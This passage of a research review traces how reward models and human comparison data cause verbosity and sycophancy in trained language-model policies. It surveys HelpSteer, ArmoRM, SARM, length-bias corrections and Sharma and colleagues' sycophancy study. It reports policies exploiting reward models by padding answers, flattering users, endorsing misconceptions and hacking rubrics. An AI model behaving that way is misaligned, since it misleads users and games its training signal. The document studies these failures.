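*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain a reward model's choices. Given two answers and which one scored higher, the explainer names behaviors that might be responsible. To test an explanation, a rewriter adds the behavior to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. The explainer is trained with DPO, using explanations that pass both tests as the chosen examples and those that fail as the rejected examples.

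Requiring both tests guards against a rewriter that improves whatever it edits, since such a rewriter would make it look as if adding a behavior raises the score but removing it does not lower the score. After training, 38% to 48% of the explanations passed both tests, depending on the models involved, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without this training. An older method that chose from a fixed list of attributes passed 19% to 23% of the time, no better than the 25% expected if each score moved up or down at random.

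Using 50 pairs of answers, He and colleagues identified six suspect preferences in a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, including padding, polished language, repeating the user's own context and precise-sounding uncertainty figures. They added these behaviors to losing answers and trained the reward model further on the edited answers. Its accuracy on a benchmark of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data instead raised it to 76.2%, so only 2.5 of the 8.5 points came from targeting the biases. They evaluated the repaired model only on pairs of answers and did not test a policy trained on it.

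Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, did carry a repair through to policies. They edited the weights $w$ that the reward model's last layer uses to turn $h$ into a score:

$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^{\top} C}{C^{\top} C}\,C$$

Here $C$ is the direction for an attribute such as length or sycophancy, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the edit. (The published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) Multiplying out shows that this changes the score exactly as Fein and colleagues' repair does if $p$ points along $C$ and $\alpha = \lambda$. The two groups choose the direction and strength differently. Liu and colleagues find $C$ with a sparse autoencoder variant trained to assign one feature to each named attribute. They make each edit as strong as possible without losing much accuracy on held-out comparisons. For a new dataset, they pick the attributes that most affect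 its scores.

Across five reward models, combined edits raised average accuracy by 7 to 18 percentage points on three benchmarks. The largest gain, from 33% to 51%, was on user votes chosen so that style was misleading, but 51% is still only about as good as guessing.

The researchers then trained two small policies with the original RM-Mistral-7B and with its edited version. They used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt, and had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the results.

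| Policy | Reward used | Quality (1–10) | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Average words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

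Training on the original reward made both policies wordier and more sycophantic. With the edited reward, Qwen's answers grew by 11 words instead of 57 and Llama's became shorter, without a loss of quality. Changing only the reward changed the trait. This is stronger evidence for the first step of a trace than a bias measured in the reward model alone.

The experiment doesn't show which edit was responsible, because the method can combine edits for up to four attributes. Sycophancy may have fallen because the edited reward favored agreement less, or because shorter answers left less room for flattery. The ratings came from a judge model and don't show whether the policies became less willing to agree with users who were right, a side effect Fein and colleagues found. Training a separate policy for each edit, and testing it with both true and false claims from users, would address both questions.

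## Do reward models built from named attributes make tracing easier?

An ordinary reward model gives an answer one score, and finding out why that score is high takes rewrites, searches or probes. Some developers build reward models that first score several named attributes, such as correctness or verbosity, and then combine those scores. If the combination is a weighted sum, anyone can calculate how much each attribute contributed.

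### Separate ratings from human raters

NVIDIA's HelpSteer collections are a major source of attribute ratings by people. In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had about 200 people rate 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on five attributes: correctness (including all the relevant facts without errors), coherence (clear and consistent expression), complexity (intellectual depth), verbosity (amount of detail) and helpfulness (the overall rating). The raters judged each answer separately, without comparing it to another. The other four ratings explained 73% of the variation in helpfulness, so about a quarter was noise or came from something not on the list.

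For a second collection, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had at least three people rate each of 21,362 answers. They gave a language model a new last layer with five outputs, often called heads, and trained it to match the ratings by minimizing squared error instead of the Bradley-Terry loss. To get a single reward, they computed

$$0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}$$

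These weights best separated good answers from bad ones on RewardBench, a public test of how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. Complexity and verbosity have a weight of zero, so length helps an answer only if it raises one of the other three scores.

Splitting the score this way reduces accuracy only slightly. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had raters compare pairs of answers that had also been rated on five attributes, then trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on each kind of data. The model scored 92.4% on RewardBench when trained on all five ratings and 93.0% when trained on helpfulness alone. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training on the comparisons gave 91.5%, or 92.7% when the loss also used how strongly raters preferred the winner. The best model, at 94.1%, was trained first on the helpfulness ratings and then on the comparisons.

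The ratings also leave out some of the reasons raters prefer one answer to another. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

These differences in accuracy are small, and RewardBench is no longer a good way to measure them. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, note that the best models score above 95% and that formatting can reveal some of the right answers. For that later collection, NVIDIA asked raters to compare responses and justify their choice in one or two sentences, not to rate attributes. Written justifications are easy to read, but training on them did not improve accuracy in the earlier matched test. Models trained to write a justification before naming the winner scored 88.1%, compared with 90.0% for models trained only to name the winner.

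### An itemized score

A reward model with four heads scores two answers to a user who believes that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Attribute | Agreeing answer | Correcting answer | Difference | Weight | Contribution | Share of the lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | 3.4 | 2.6 | +0.8 | 0.7 | +0.56 | 140% |
| Correctness | 2.8 | 3.0 | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.16 | −40% |
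| Coherence | 3.6 | 3.4 | +0.2 | 0.5 | +0.10 | 25% |
| Verbosity | 2.4 | 1.4 | +1.0 | −0.1 | −0.10 | −25% |
| Total | | | | | +0.40 | 100% |

The agreeing answer leads by 0.40, and the helpfulness score accounts for more than all of that lead, because correctness and verbosity count against the answer. This narrows the second step of the trace to checking whether raters gave agreeing answers higher helpfulness ratings. The scores don't show why they would have.

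The split is also less certain than the table suggests. In HelpSteer2, ratings of helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94. By the formula for correlated attributes given earlier, they would favor different answers in only about 11% of pairs, which leaves little evidence about how much weight each deserves. Suppose another model gave helpfulness a weight of 0.3 and correctness 1.2. On answers like those in HelpSteer2, its scores would typically differ from the first model's by about 0.17, while the scores have a standard deviation of about 1.9, so most comparisons would barely distinguish the two models. But on the Great Wall pair, helpfulness would now contribute +0.24 and correctness −0.24, and the agreeing answer's lead would disappear. A pleasant falsehood is one of the few cases in which helpfulness and correctness favor different answers, so the weights matter most where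 the data provides the least evidence about them.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

Fixed attribute weights don't suit every prompt, since safety matters more for a question about explosives than for an algebra problem. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* with ArmoRM, which became a standard point of comparison for later models. They froze an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters and used linear regression on its last activations to predict ratings of 19 attributes, such as honesty, safety and code readability. The ratings came from eight datasets. A small gating network, trained on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, then reads the prompt and gives the 19 scores weights that add up to one.

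They found that most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity, so they subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each. The final score is

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i g_i(x)\,\big(s_i(x,y) - \lambda_i\, s_{\text{verbosity}}(x,y)\big)$$

where $g_i(x)$ is the weight for attribute $i$ on this prompt and $s_i$ is its score. They set each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected score had no rank correlation with the verbosity score on one reference dataset. The correction may not hold for other answers, such as those a policy writes late in training.

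ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary model that supplied its activations. The comparison isn't matched, because ArmoRM also learned from the attribute ratings.

Two answers to the same prompt get the same gating weights, so a table like the one above still works. Averages over many prompts are harder to itemize. Suppose agreeing raises the helpfulness score by 0.5 on personal questions and lowers it by 0.5 on factual ones, and half the prompts are of each kind. On average, agreeing doesn't change the helpfulness score. But if the gating network gives helpfulness a weight of 0.6 on personal questions and 0.2 on factual ones, the average contribution is (0.30 − 0.10)/2, or +0.10. This reward for agreement comes from how the weights vary between prompts. The gating network learned those weights from comparisons that don't record why one answer was preferred,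 so part of the original puzzle remains in the weights.

### Scores from a prompted language model

Collecting attribute ratings from people is expensive, but a language model can supply them instead. In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) wrote 13 prompts that each ask a model to grade one feature, such as factuality, readability, repetitiveness or whether the answer is too long. They added the answer's length as a fourteenth feature, put all the features on the same scale and fitted a logistic regression to human comparisons. An answer's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its fitted coefficient.

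With only 14 numbers to fit, such a model has little room to memorize quirks of its data. Go and colleagues trained two copies on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons and used one to pick the best of up to 256 answers. The two copies' scores stayed much closer together than the scores of two ordinary reward models trained the same way. Go and colleagues also repeated the gold-model experiment of Gao and colleagues, and the gap between the learned score and the gold score grew more slowly than with an ordinary model.

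To test quality, each reward model picked the best of 16 answers, and the language model Claude 2 compared the pick with a random one. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons, the compositional model's picks won 74% of the time, compared with 59% for an ordinary model with the same backbone. On comparisons from an online forum, the figures were 58% and 56%, a difference well within the margin of error.

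This model's itemized scores come from a language model's judgments of an answer. If that grader wrongly judges that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, an answer that says so earns points for factuality. The regression also includes a penalty that keeps only the most important features, so a feature with no weight may have been dropped because it overlaps with one that was kept. Finally, someone has to think of the features beforehand. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) describes a method that finds them automatically. Its features predicted preferences about as well as the same number of hand-written ones, and better when more were used, which suggests that the hand-written list left out things that raters respond to.

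### Scores built from sparse features

The sparse autoencoders that researchers use to inspect finished reward models can also become part of one. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, did this with SARM. They trained an autoencoder on activations halfway through a language model, using the last token of each sentence so that the features would reflect whole statements. Then they discarded the model's upper half, kept the autoencoder's encoder fixed, and trained the lower half and a final set of weights on about 80,000 comparisons. The score is

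$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

where $z_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active and $w_i$ is its learned weight. In the version built from an 8-billion-parameter model, at most 192 of about 65,000 features are active for any answer, so an itemized score is a list of up to 192 products.

GPT-4o named the features after reading passages that activated them. One feature, which it described as harmful actions and advice, has a weight of −0.000877, and another, about calculations and programming, has +0.000801. Increasing the weight of one safety feature raised the scores of safe answers to safety questions and left other scores mostly unchanged.

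The names still need checking. GPT-4o linked one positively weighted feature to communication, privacy and ethics. The passages that activated it include a warning never to request sensitive information by email, but also "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A policy could earn this feature's reward with a polite closing line, which the name doesn't suggest.

SARM scored 73.6 on the harder RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an ordinary Skywork model with nearly twice as many parameters and 66.5 for ArmoRM. So reward models with readable scores need not be less accurate. But when Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a randomly initialized layer of the same size, the model still scored 68.4, which means much of its accuracy doesn't depend on features that anyone can name.

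The reward model in *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is somewhat less readable. It uses the 128 features most typical of good answers in a small dataset and the 128 most typical of bad ones, and measures how far an answer's activations point along each feature's direction. A small neural network with a hidden layer turns these 256 measurements into a score. Because the network can combine them nonlinearly, their contributions don't simply add up, and an itemized table would only approximate how the score was reached.

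The choice of features also had only a small effect on accuracy. The model scored 94.4%, 90.2% and 93.6% on three tests with chosen directions, and 93.0%, 88.0% and 90.7% with random ones. A version that used all the activations directly did as well or slightly better, at 94.7%, 90.3% and 93.6%.

### Does a head measure what its name says?

How closely a helpfulness head tracks answer length depends partly on who gave the ratings. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness correlates at only 0.08 with answer length in characters, down from 0.20 in the first HelpSteer. Scores from ArmoRM's heads, by contrast, mostly rose with verbosity. GPT-4 supplied the ratings for several of those heads, and all 19 take as input the activations of a model already trained on ordinary comparisons.

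ArmoRM has two helpfulness heads, one trained on human ratings and the other on GPT-4 ratings collected under different instructions. Wang, Xiong and colleagues kept both because the ratings might mean different things. This helps with tracing because each head corresponds to a particular dataset and source of ratings. For example, an analyst who finds that the GPT-4 head rewards agreement knows to read the GPT-4 ratings.

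The labels also overlap because good answers tend to be good in several ways at once. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) gives this as the reason to expect attribute scores to rise with overall preference. Raters may also let a good impression on one attribute raise their ratings on others, which would produce the same correlations. Some attributes are harder to rate consistently than others. In HelpSteer2, agreement between raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.79 for helpfulness and correctness but only 0.43 for coherence, which still has a weight of 0.45 in the reward.

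Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared ArmoRM's internal directions for four qualities and found cosine similarities between 0.34 and 0.95, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. In an ordinary Skywork model they ranged from 0.53 to 0.92, so ArmoRM's separate heads had not cleanly distinguished the qualities.

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) splits preferences into components statistically instead of starting from a list of named attributes. This avoids unreliable names, but someone has to work out afterward what each component means.

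Nadaf also tested whether contributions to the score identify the parts of a network that matter. The layers' contributions sum exactly to the score. Nadaf compared the size of each component's contribution with how much the score changed after replacing that component's activations with those from the other answer in the pair. The average rank correlation was −0.03 in ArmoRM and −0.26 in the Skywork model. The test used only one pair for each of three qualities, but it illustrates a general limit. Lowering a feature's weight in SARM changes the score by exactly the itemized amount, but editing the answer to remove whatever the feature stands for may change many other features too.

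### Do the parts predict what a policy learns?

Under weak optimization pressure, the itemization carries over to the policy. If the reward is a weighted sum, the covariance that determines the change in a trait $g$ splits into the same parts:

$$\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, r) = \sum_i \beta\, w_i\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, s_i)$$

If the invented scores in the table are typical and 40% of the reference model's answers agree with the user, training at β = 1 raises agreement by about 9.6 percentage points. Helpfulness adds 13.4 points and coherence 2.4, while correctness removes 3.8 and verbosity 2.4. Under strong optimization pressure, there is no longer a unique way to divide the change among the attributes, because $e^{\beta r}$ multiplies their effects instead of adding them. The policy may also find answers that a head scores too highly, and the itemized score will then include points for correctness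 that the answers don't have.

NVIDIA's own experiments show the limits of using the reward formula alone to explain a model's behavior. The HelpSteer2 reward gives correctness its largest weight. Yet when Wang and colleagues trained a policy on that reward with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, its score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, fell from 0.603 to 0.563. When they used the same reward to choose winning and losing responses for DPO, starting from a model already trained with one round of DPO, the score stayed at 0.63. They suspect that the PPO policy drifted because its training prompts contained few multiple-choice questions, the test's format. If so, breaking the reward into attributes would not reveal the cause.

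Few studies have tested whether reward models built from named attributes predict the traits of policies trained on them. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trained policies on mixtures of ArmoRM's attribute scores but also graded the results with ArmoRM, so any error in an attribute score would affect both the training and the test. The SparseRM paper used its reward model to filter the training pairs for several rounds of DPO. On one safety test, the resulting policy preferred the safer answer 79.9% of the time, compared with 78.7% when the filter used all the activations. The paper measured overall safety and truthfulness but did not test whether any particular feature predicted a change in behavior.

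The closest test, *BA-DPO* (2026), looked at only one attribute, length. It estimates from comparisons alone that raters' preference for longer answers multiplied a longer answer's odds of winning by 2.7. Training with DPO on those comparisons then made answers 96 tokens longer on average. The estimate predicted that answers would get longer, but it couldn't predict by how much.

Nadaf proposes a stricter experiment but has not yet run it. A developer would leave one quality out of a reward model's evaluation, use an index to predict which quality a policy will neglect, and then train a policy to see whether the predicted quality is the one that gets worse.

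## Why does training on human comparisons make answers longer?

Length is the easiest trait to trace because a program can count tokens. Singhal and colleagues traced it in 2023, using 7-billion-parameter policies and reward models built on Meta's first Llama. Reinforcement learning with PPO lengthened the average answer from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, a set of 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to open questions. The average grew from 203 tokens to 257 on Stack, their set of 100,000 pairs from Stack Exchange, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD, a set of 40,000 pairs in which a language model wrote both answers.

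Before training, the WebGPT model used one sentence to explain why adults don't roll out of bed. After training, it used seven, including one about medication.

### How much of the reward gain was length?

Training raised the average score on WebGPT by 0.82. To see how much of this was due to length, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared scores only within a bucket:

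$$\text{gain at equal length} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big(\bar r_b^{\text{ after}} - \bar r_b^{\text{ before}}\big)$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bucket $b$, $\bar r_b$ is their average score, and $n$ is the total number of answers. The gain at equal length was 0.02, or 2% of the total gain. The share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already close to the length limit and had less room to grow.

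The 2% figure is based on few answers, because hardly any WebGPT answers were as short after training as before. With the stricter KL penalty, answers from before and after training overlapped more in length, and the share rose to 15%, so longer answers still accounted for 85% of the gain.

Next, they replaced the reward model with a formula that only counts tokens. An answer's reward was $1 - |\text{length}/L - 1|$, which is highest at a target length $L$ (156 tokens on WebGPT). They also tried drawing eight answers from the untrained policy and keeping the longest. Simulated raters, built on OpenAI models, compared each method's answers with those of the model before training:

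| Method | WebGPT: tokens, win rate | Stack: tokens, win rate | RLCD: tokens, win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 100, 50% | 203, 50% | 59, 50% |
| Learned reward | 230, 58% | 257, 58% | 94, 63% |
| Length-only reward | 118, 56% | 252, 59% | 98, 64% |
| Longest of eight | 141, 48% | 249, 57% | 117, 52% |

Training on length alone nearly matched training on the learned reward in every setting, so the reward models added little beyond rewarding length. But the simulated raters didn't simply choose longer answers. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight samples was longer than the answers from length-only training but did worse. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the policy reaches the target length by being more descriptive. Without the penalty, length-only training had a win rate of just 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

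They then tried to stop the growth by changing the optimization. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards by their running mean and spread kept answers at 128 tokens. The simulated raters liked these about as much as the 230-token answers (49% to 51%), so most of the extra length had not improved their ratings. Other changes, such as a stronger KL penalty or dropping long answers from training, also shortened answers, often with some loss of quality. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward made training fail on two of the three datasets. No change to the optimization brought answers back to their original length, which pointed to the reward model as the main source of the growth.

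### From the reward model to the comparisons

The preference data leaned only slightly toward longer answers. Singhal and colleagues counted how often the longer answer had won. They then measured the correlation between score and length among eight answers to the same prompt:

| Dataset | Longer answer won | Score–length correlation | Correlation after balancing | Accuracy | Accuracy after balancing |
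| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | −0.13 | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | −0.09 | 70% | 61.9% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 | 80% | 73.1% |

Human comparisons often favor longer answers by about this much. The longer answer won 58% of the test pairs that *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) took from HH-RLHF. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of about 57% for both Chatbot Arena and PRISM.

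WebGPT has the weakest lean toward longer answers but the strongest correlation between length and reward. This is possible because the correlation measures how closely scores follow length, not how many points a longer answer gains. A reward model that had learned nothing except a slight preference for length would have a correlation of 1. The WebGPT model predicted raters' choices only six percentage points better than always picking the longer answer would, so length dominated its scores largely because it had learned little else.

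Singhal and colleagues tracked how far the reward model scored the preferred answer above the rejected one in each pair over several passes through the training data. For most pairs the difference stayed near zero. When the model was confident, it usually favored the longer answer, whether or not people had preferred it. They concluded that a small number of easy pairs had taught the model to rely on length.

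To balance a dataset, researchers discarded pairs until, for every difference in length, the longer answer won as often as it lost. This removed the correlation between length and reward on WebGPT and Stack, but it lowered accuracy by about eight or nine points, leaving the WebGPT model barely better than guessing. On RLCD the correlation hardly changed, possibly because the winning answers in that dataset were generated under instructions to be helpful. A reward model that had learned to recognize helpful content would still score longer answers higher if they contained more of it.

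The policy trained on the balanced Stack data wrote answers of 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and simulated raters preferred them to the ordinary policy's answers 57% of the time. Only the comparisons had changed, so this is direct evidence for the second step of the trace. On RLCD, balancing also shortened answers, from 94 tokens to 82, but lowered their quality.

A lower correlation doesn't guarantee shorter answers either. Singhal and colleagues added pairs in which the losing answer was written for a different prompt. This cut the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.43 without hurting accuracy, but answers on RLCD grew to 112 tokens, longer than with ordinary training.

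Reinforcement learning doesn't lengthen answers for every reward, and comparisons about qualities other than helpfulness can favor shorter ones. When the same team trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, the model's scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and PPO did not lengthen answers. Short answers, such as refusals, are often harmless.

DPO also lengthened answers on all three datasets, for example from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT. Some of this growth may arise during optimization. Lamparth and colleagues describe earlier work by Park and colleagues, who found that DPO's implicit reward correlated only weakly with length on the preference data but substantially on the trained policy's own answers.

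### When length carries information

Raters who choose a longer answer may want the extra information in it. Adding a relevant fact also adds tokens, so comparing answers of equal length removes some of the value of information along with the value of length. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) reports a small user study of a health assistant in which participants tended to scan long answers but said they valued them for being comprehensive. Zhao and colleagues' correction assumes that human preferences are independent of length, though they concede that this may not be true.

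Correcting for length can do damage on prompts for which raters favor the longer answer. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Bu and colleagues in which balancing the data, or splitting length off into its own part of the reward model, more than doubled the failure rate on these prompts.

Separating a preference for length from a preference for information requires three versions of an answer: a short one, one padded to twice the length with nothing new, and one of that same length with relevant new facts. Raters compare the short version with the padded one to show whether they value length itself, then compare the two long versions to show how much they value information. The reward model then scores the same pairs.

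Bharadwaj and colleagues come close to the first comparison with their rewritten pairs, where the reward models gave longer answers higher scores but the raters did not favor them. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) uses reward scores to compare answers lengthened with on-topic material to answers lengthened with off-topic material. Having people judge those pairs too would show how much of the reward for length matches human preferences.

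### Which corrections work?

In *Loose lips sink ships*, an early correction, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a large and a small reward model together on the same comparisons. They added noise to the small model's input so that it could learn little beyond simple cues such as length. Because the small model captured those cues, training put less pressure on the large model to learn them. They discarded the small model before reinforcement learning.

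To measure the length bias, Zhao and colleagues trained a small network to predict an ordinary reward model's score from an answer's length alone. The predicted score rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattened or even fell slightly, so a fixed penalty per token would not match the bias. They then continued training the reward model, adding the absolute correlation between its scores and the network's predictions to the loss.

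Before the correction, the reward model built on Qwen2.5 agreed with raters 81% of the time when they chose the longer answer and 57% when they chose the shorter one. After the correction, these figures were 74% and 66%, while overall accuracy stayed at about 70%. In DPO on pairs labeled by the reward model, the correction shortened the policy's answers from 254 tokens to 174 and raised the length-adjusted win rate from 58.6% to 62.2%. A fixed penalty per token resulted in 227-token answers and a length-adjusted win rate of 57.7%. Zhao and colleagues did not test the correction with reinforcement learning.

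Some corrections for length improve benchmark results but don't reliably help in use. Huang and colleagues fitted the average score at each length across many prompts and subtracted it. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports that this raised the RewardBench results of 33 reward models by 3.11 points on average. When Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models, the average strength of the correlation between length and score across prompts fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But training and best-of-N compare answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the average strength rose from 0.103 to 0.116, with three models switching from favoring longer answers to favoring shorter ones. With best-of-64, the correction improved the length-adjusted win rate for two reward models and lowered it for two.

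Fein and colleagues' fix, fitted on long and short answers to the same prompt, brought the correlation within prompts closer to zero in all five models and improved the win rate for four of them.

Penalizing length during training can worsen other traits. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO and subtracted a fixed amount per token from the reward. The strongest penalty cut answers from 204 tokens to 170 and left accuracy on multiple-choice questions unchanged. But accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, and the model's stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. They suggest that the penalty removed hedging, which reward models already tend to score low. They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a correction that worked from one that shifted the problem to another trait. To tell the difference, a developer has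 to optimize against the corrected reward and measure the other traits too. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none came with enough reported evidence to tell which had happened.

The form of the penalty matters as well. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, point out that subtracting a penalty lets a policy earn reward just by being brief, however bad the answer. They multiplied the reward instead:

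$$\hat R = R \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

Here $\ell$ is the answer's length, $\bar\ell$ is the average length of the sampled answers to that prompt, and $R$ lies between 0 and 1. With the paper's setting of α = 0.33, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. Shortening the longer answer to average length adds 0.13 to the reward if $R$ is 0.9 but only 0.015 if $R$ is 0.1, so being brief raises the reward mainly when the answer is good.

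### Are current models verbose for this reason?

Newer reward models follow length much less closely than those of 2023. Lamparth and colleagues measured a correlation of only 0.13 between Skywork-V2-8B's scores and length among answers to the same prompt, and Fein and colleagues found that it often penalized padding in mathematics. Yet when Li and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B against this reward model with ordinary GRPO, the average answer on a chat benchmark grew from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. With the multiplied reward, the average stayed at 1,178 tokens and the benchmark score was slightly higher (92.8 against 90.6), so the extra length was not necessary for the improvement.

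Lamparth and colleagues saw answers grow far less, from 192 tokens to 204, with the same reward model and no penalty. They had capped answers at 256 tokens during training, which may explain much of the difference. A weak correlation in the reward model therefore doesn't guarantee that a policy's answers will stay short.

Commercial models are still wordy. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) compared models' answers to legal questions with expert answers averaging 536 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320 words, and the extra text was mostly headings, background and undisputed points. Models with longer answers tended to be more accurate, but GPT-5.5 had the second-highest accuracy with about 990 words. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) tested prompts that need only a short answer and found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the least wordy model overall. Newer models tended to give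 longer answers, but the trend was slight.

Human comparisons may be only part of the reason. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, in the rubrics it analyzed, 90.2% of the weight was on items that reward an answer for containing something and 8.6% was on items that penalize errors or unwanted content. During training, the policy satisfied more of the first kind of item and slightly fewer of the second, and its answers became longer and contained more incorrect claims. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) proposes giving more weight to items that penalize unwanted content, so that an answer can't make up for errors by adding material. The companies behind the leading commercial models don't publish their reward models or comparisons, so outsiders can't determine how much of the length of those models' answers comes from raters and how much from rubrics.

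## How much of sycophancy comes from human preferences?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them whether or not they are right. Researchers have traced it further than any other trait except length. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al.), the best-known of these studies, examined the human comparisons, a reward model and the resulting policies in turn. It found some evidence at every stage that human preferences contribute to sycophancy, but it also found sycophancy that was present before the reward model was used.

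### The tilt in the comparisons

Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. The researchers then fitted

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

where $\phi_i$ is +1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B does and 0 if they tie. The regression was Bayesian: it started from the assumption that each effect $\alpha_i$ was close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative.

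The fitted model predicted 71.3% of choices on new pairs. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72%. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though an authoritative tone was more predictive in some versions of the analysis. Truthful answers also had an advantage.

No feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. An answer that agrees with the user would therefore beat an otherwise equal one at most about 56% of the time. That is close to the size of the preference that strong optimization amplified in the Great Wall example.

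The 6-point advantage is for answers that are otherwise equal. If agreeing answers also tend to be more empathetic, the regression attributes part of their success to empathy, so their total advantage may be larger.

The feature is also broader than sycophancy. GPT-4 had to say which answer "agrees better with the preferences, biases, and beliefs" of the user. If a user mentions being a vegetarian, an answer with vegetarian recipes fits that description, and raters should prefer it. Part of the measured preference is probably for answers that follow the user's wishes, and the regression can't separate this from a preference for answers that endorse the user's mistakes.

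### Convincing falsehoods

To test false beliefs directly, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight difficulty levels by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each. "Climate change is a hoax" was among the easiest and "the sun is yellow when viewed from space" among the hardest. A language model instructed to deceive wrote paragraphs supporting each claim, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. They compared these paragraphs with two kinds of truthful answer, a bare correction ("I don't think that's right.") and a paragraph explaining the mistake.

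The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic paragraph above a correction with no explanation for 95% of the claims. This may be more because it favors full answers than because it favors agreement. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic paragraph, but on the hardest claims the sycophantic paragraph still scored higher 45% of the time.

Five crowdworkers also judged each pair of answers, one sycophantic and one that corrected the user's false belief and explained why. They tended to prefer the correction, though less reliably as the claims got harder. These workers were not the users who held the false belief, so flattery explains little of why they sometimes preferred the sycophantic answer. They were also told not to look anything up, and more likely shared the mistake or found the argument for it convincing.

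Hiring independent raters would reduce a preference for being agreed with, but it would not help raters who cannot tell that a claim is false. They would need sources, time or expertise. Some choices that count as errors in this test may also be reasonable. The hardest level includes arguable claims, such as that processed food has made human diets worse than they used to be, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the misconceptions they tested may be true.

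They then used the reward model to choose among 4,096 answers from the model instructed to deceive. This reduced sycophancy overall, but on the hardest claims about 75% of the selected answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that picked a truthful answer whenever there was one. So for roughly half of the hardest claims, the reward model selected a sycophantic answer when a truthful one was available.

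Part of the problem was how the reward model applied what it had learned. When the researchers began the conversation with a request for factual accuracy, the same reward model chose truthful answers more often, so it could separate true answers from false ones better than its ordinary scores suggested.

### Mixed results in the policy

Sharma and colleagues measured three forms of sycophancy while optimizing against Claude 2's reward model. Feedback sycophancy means judging an argument more kindly when the user likes it. Answer sycophancy means changing an answer to fit the user's guess. Mimicry means repeating a user's mistake, in this case the wrong poet's name when asked to analyze a poem.

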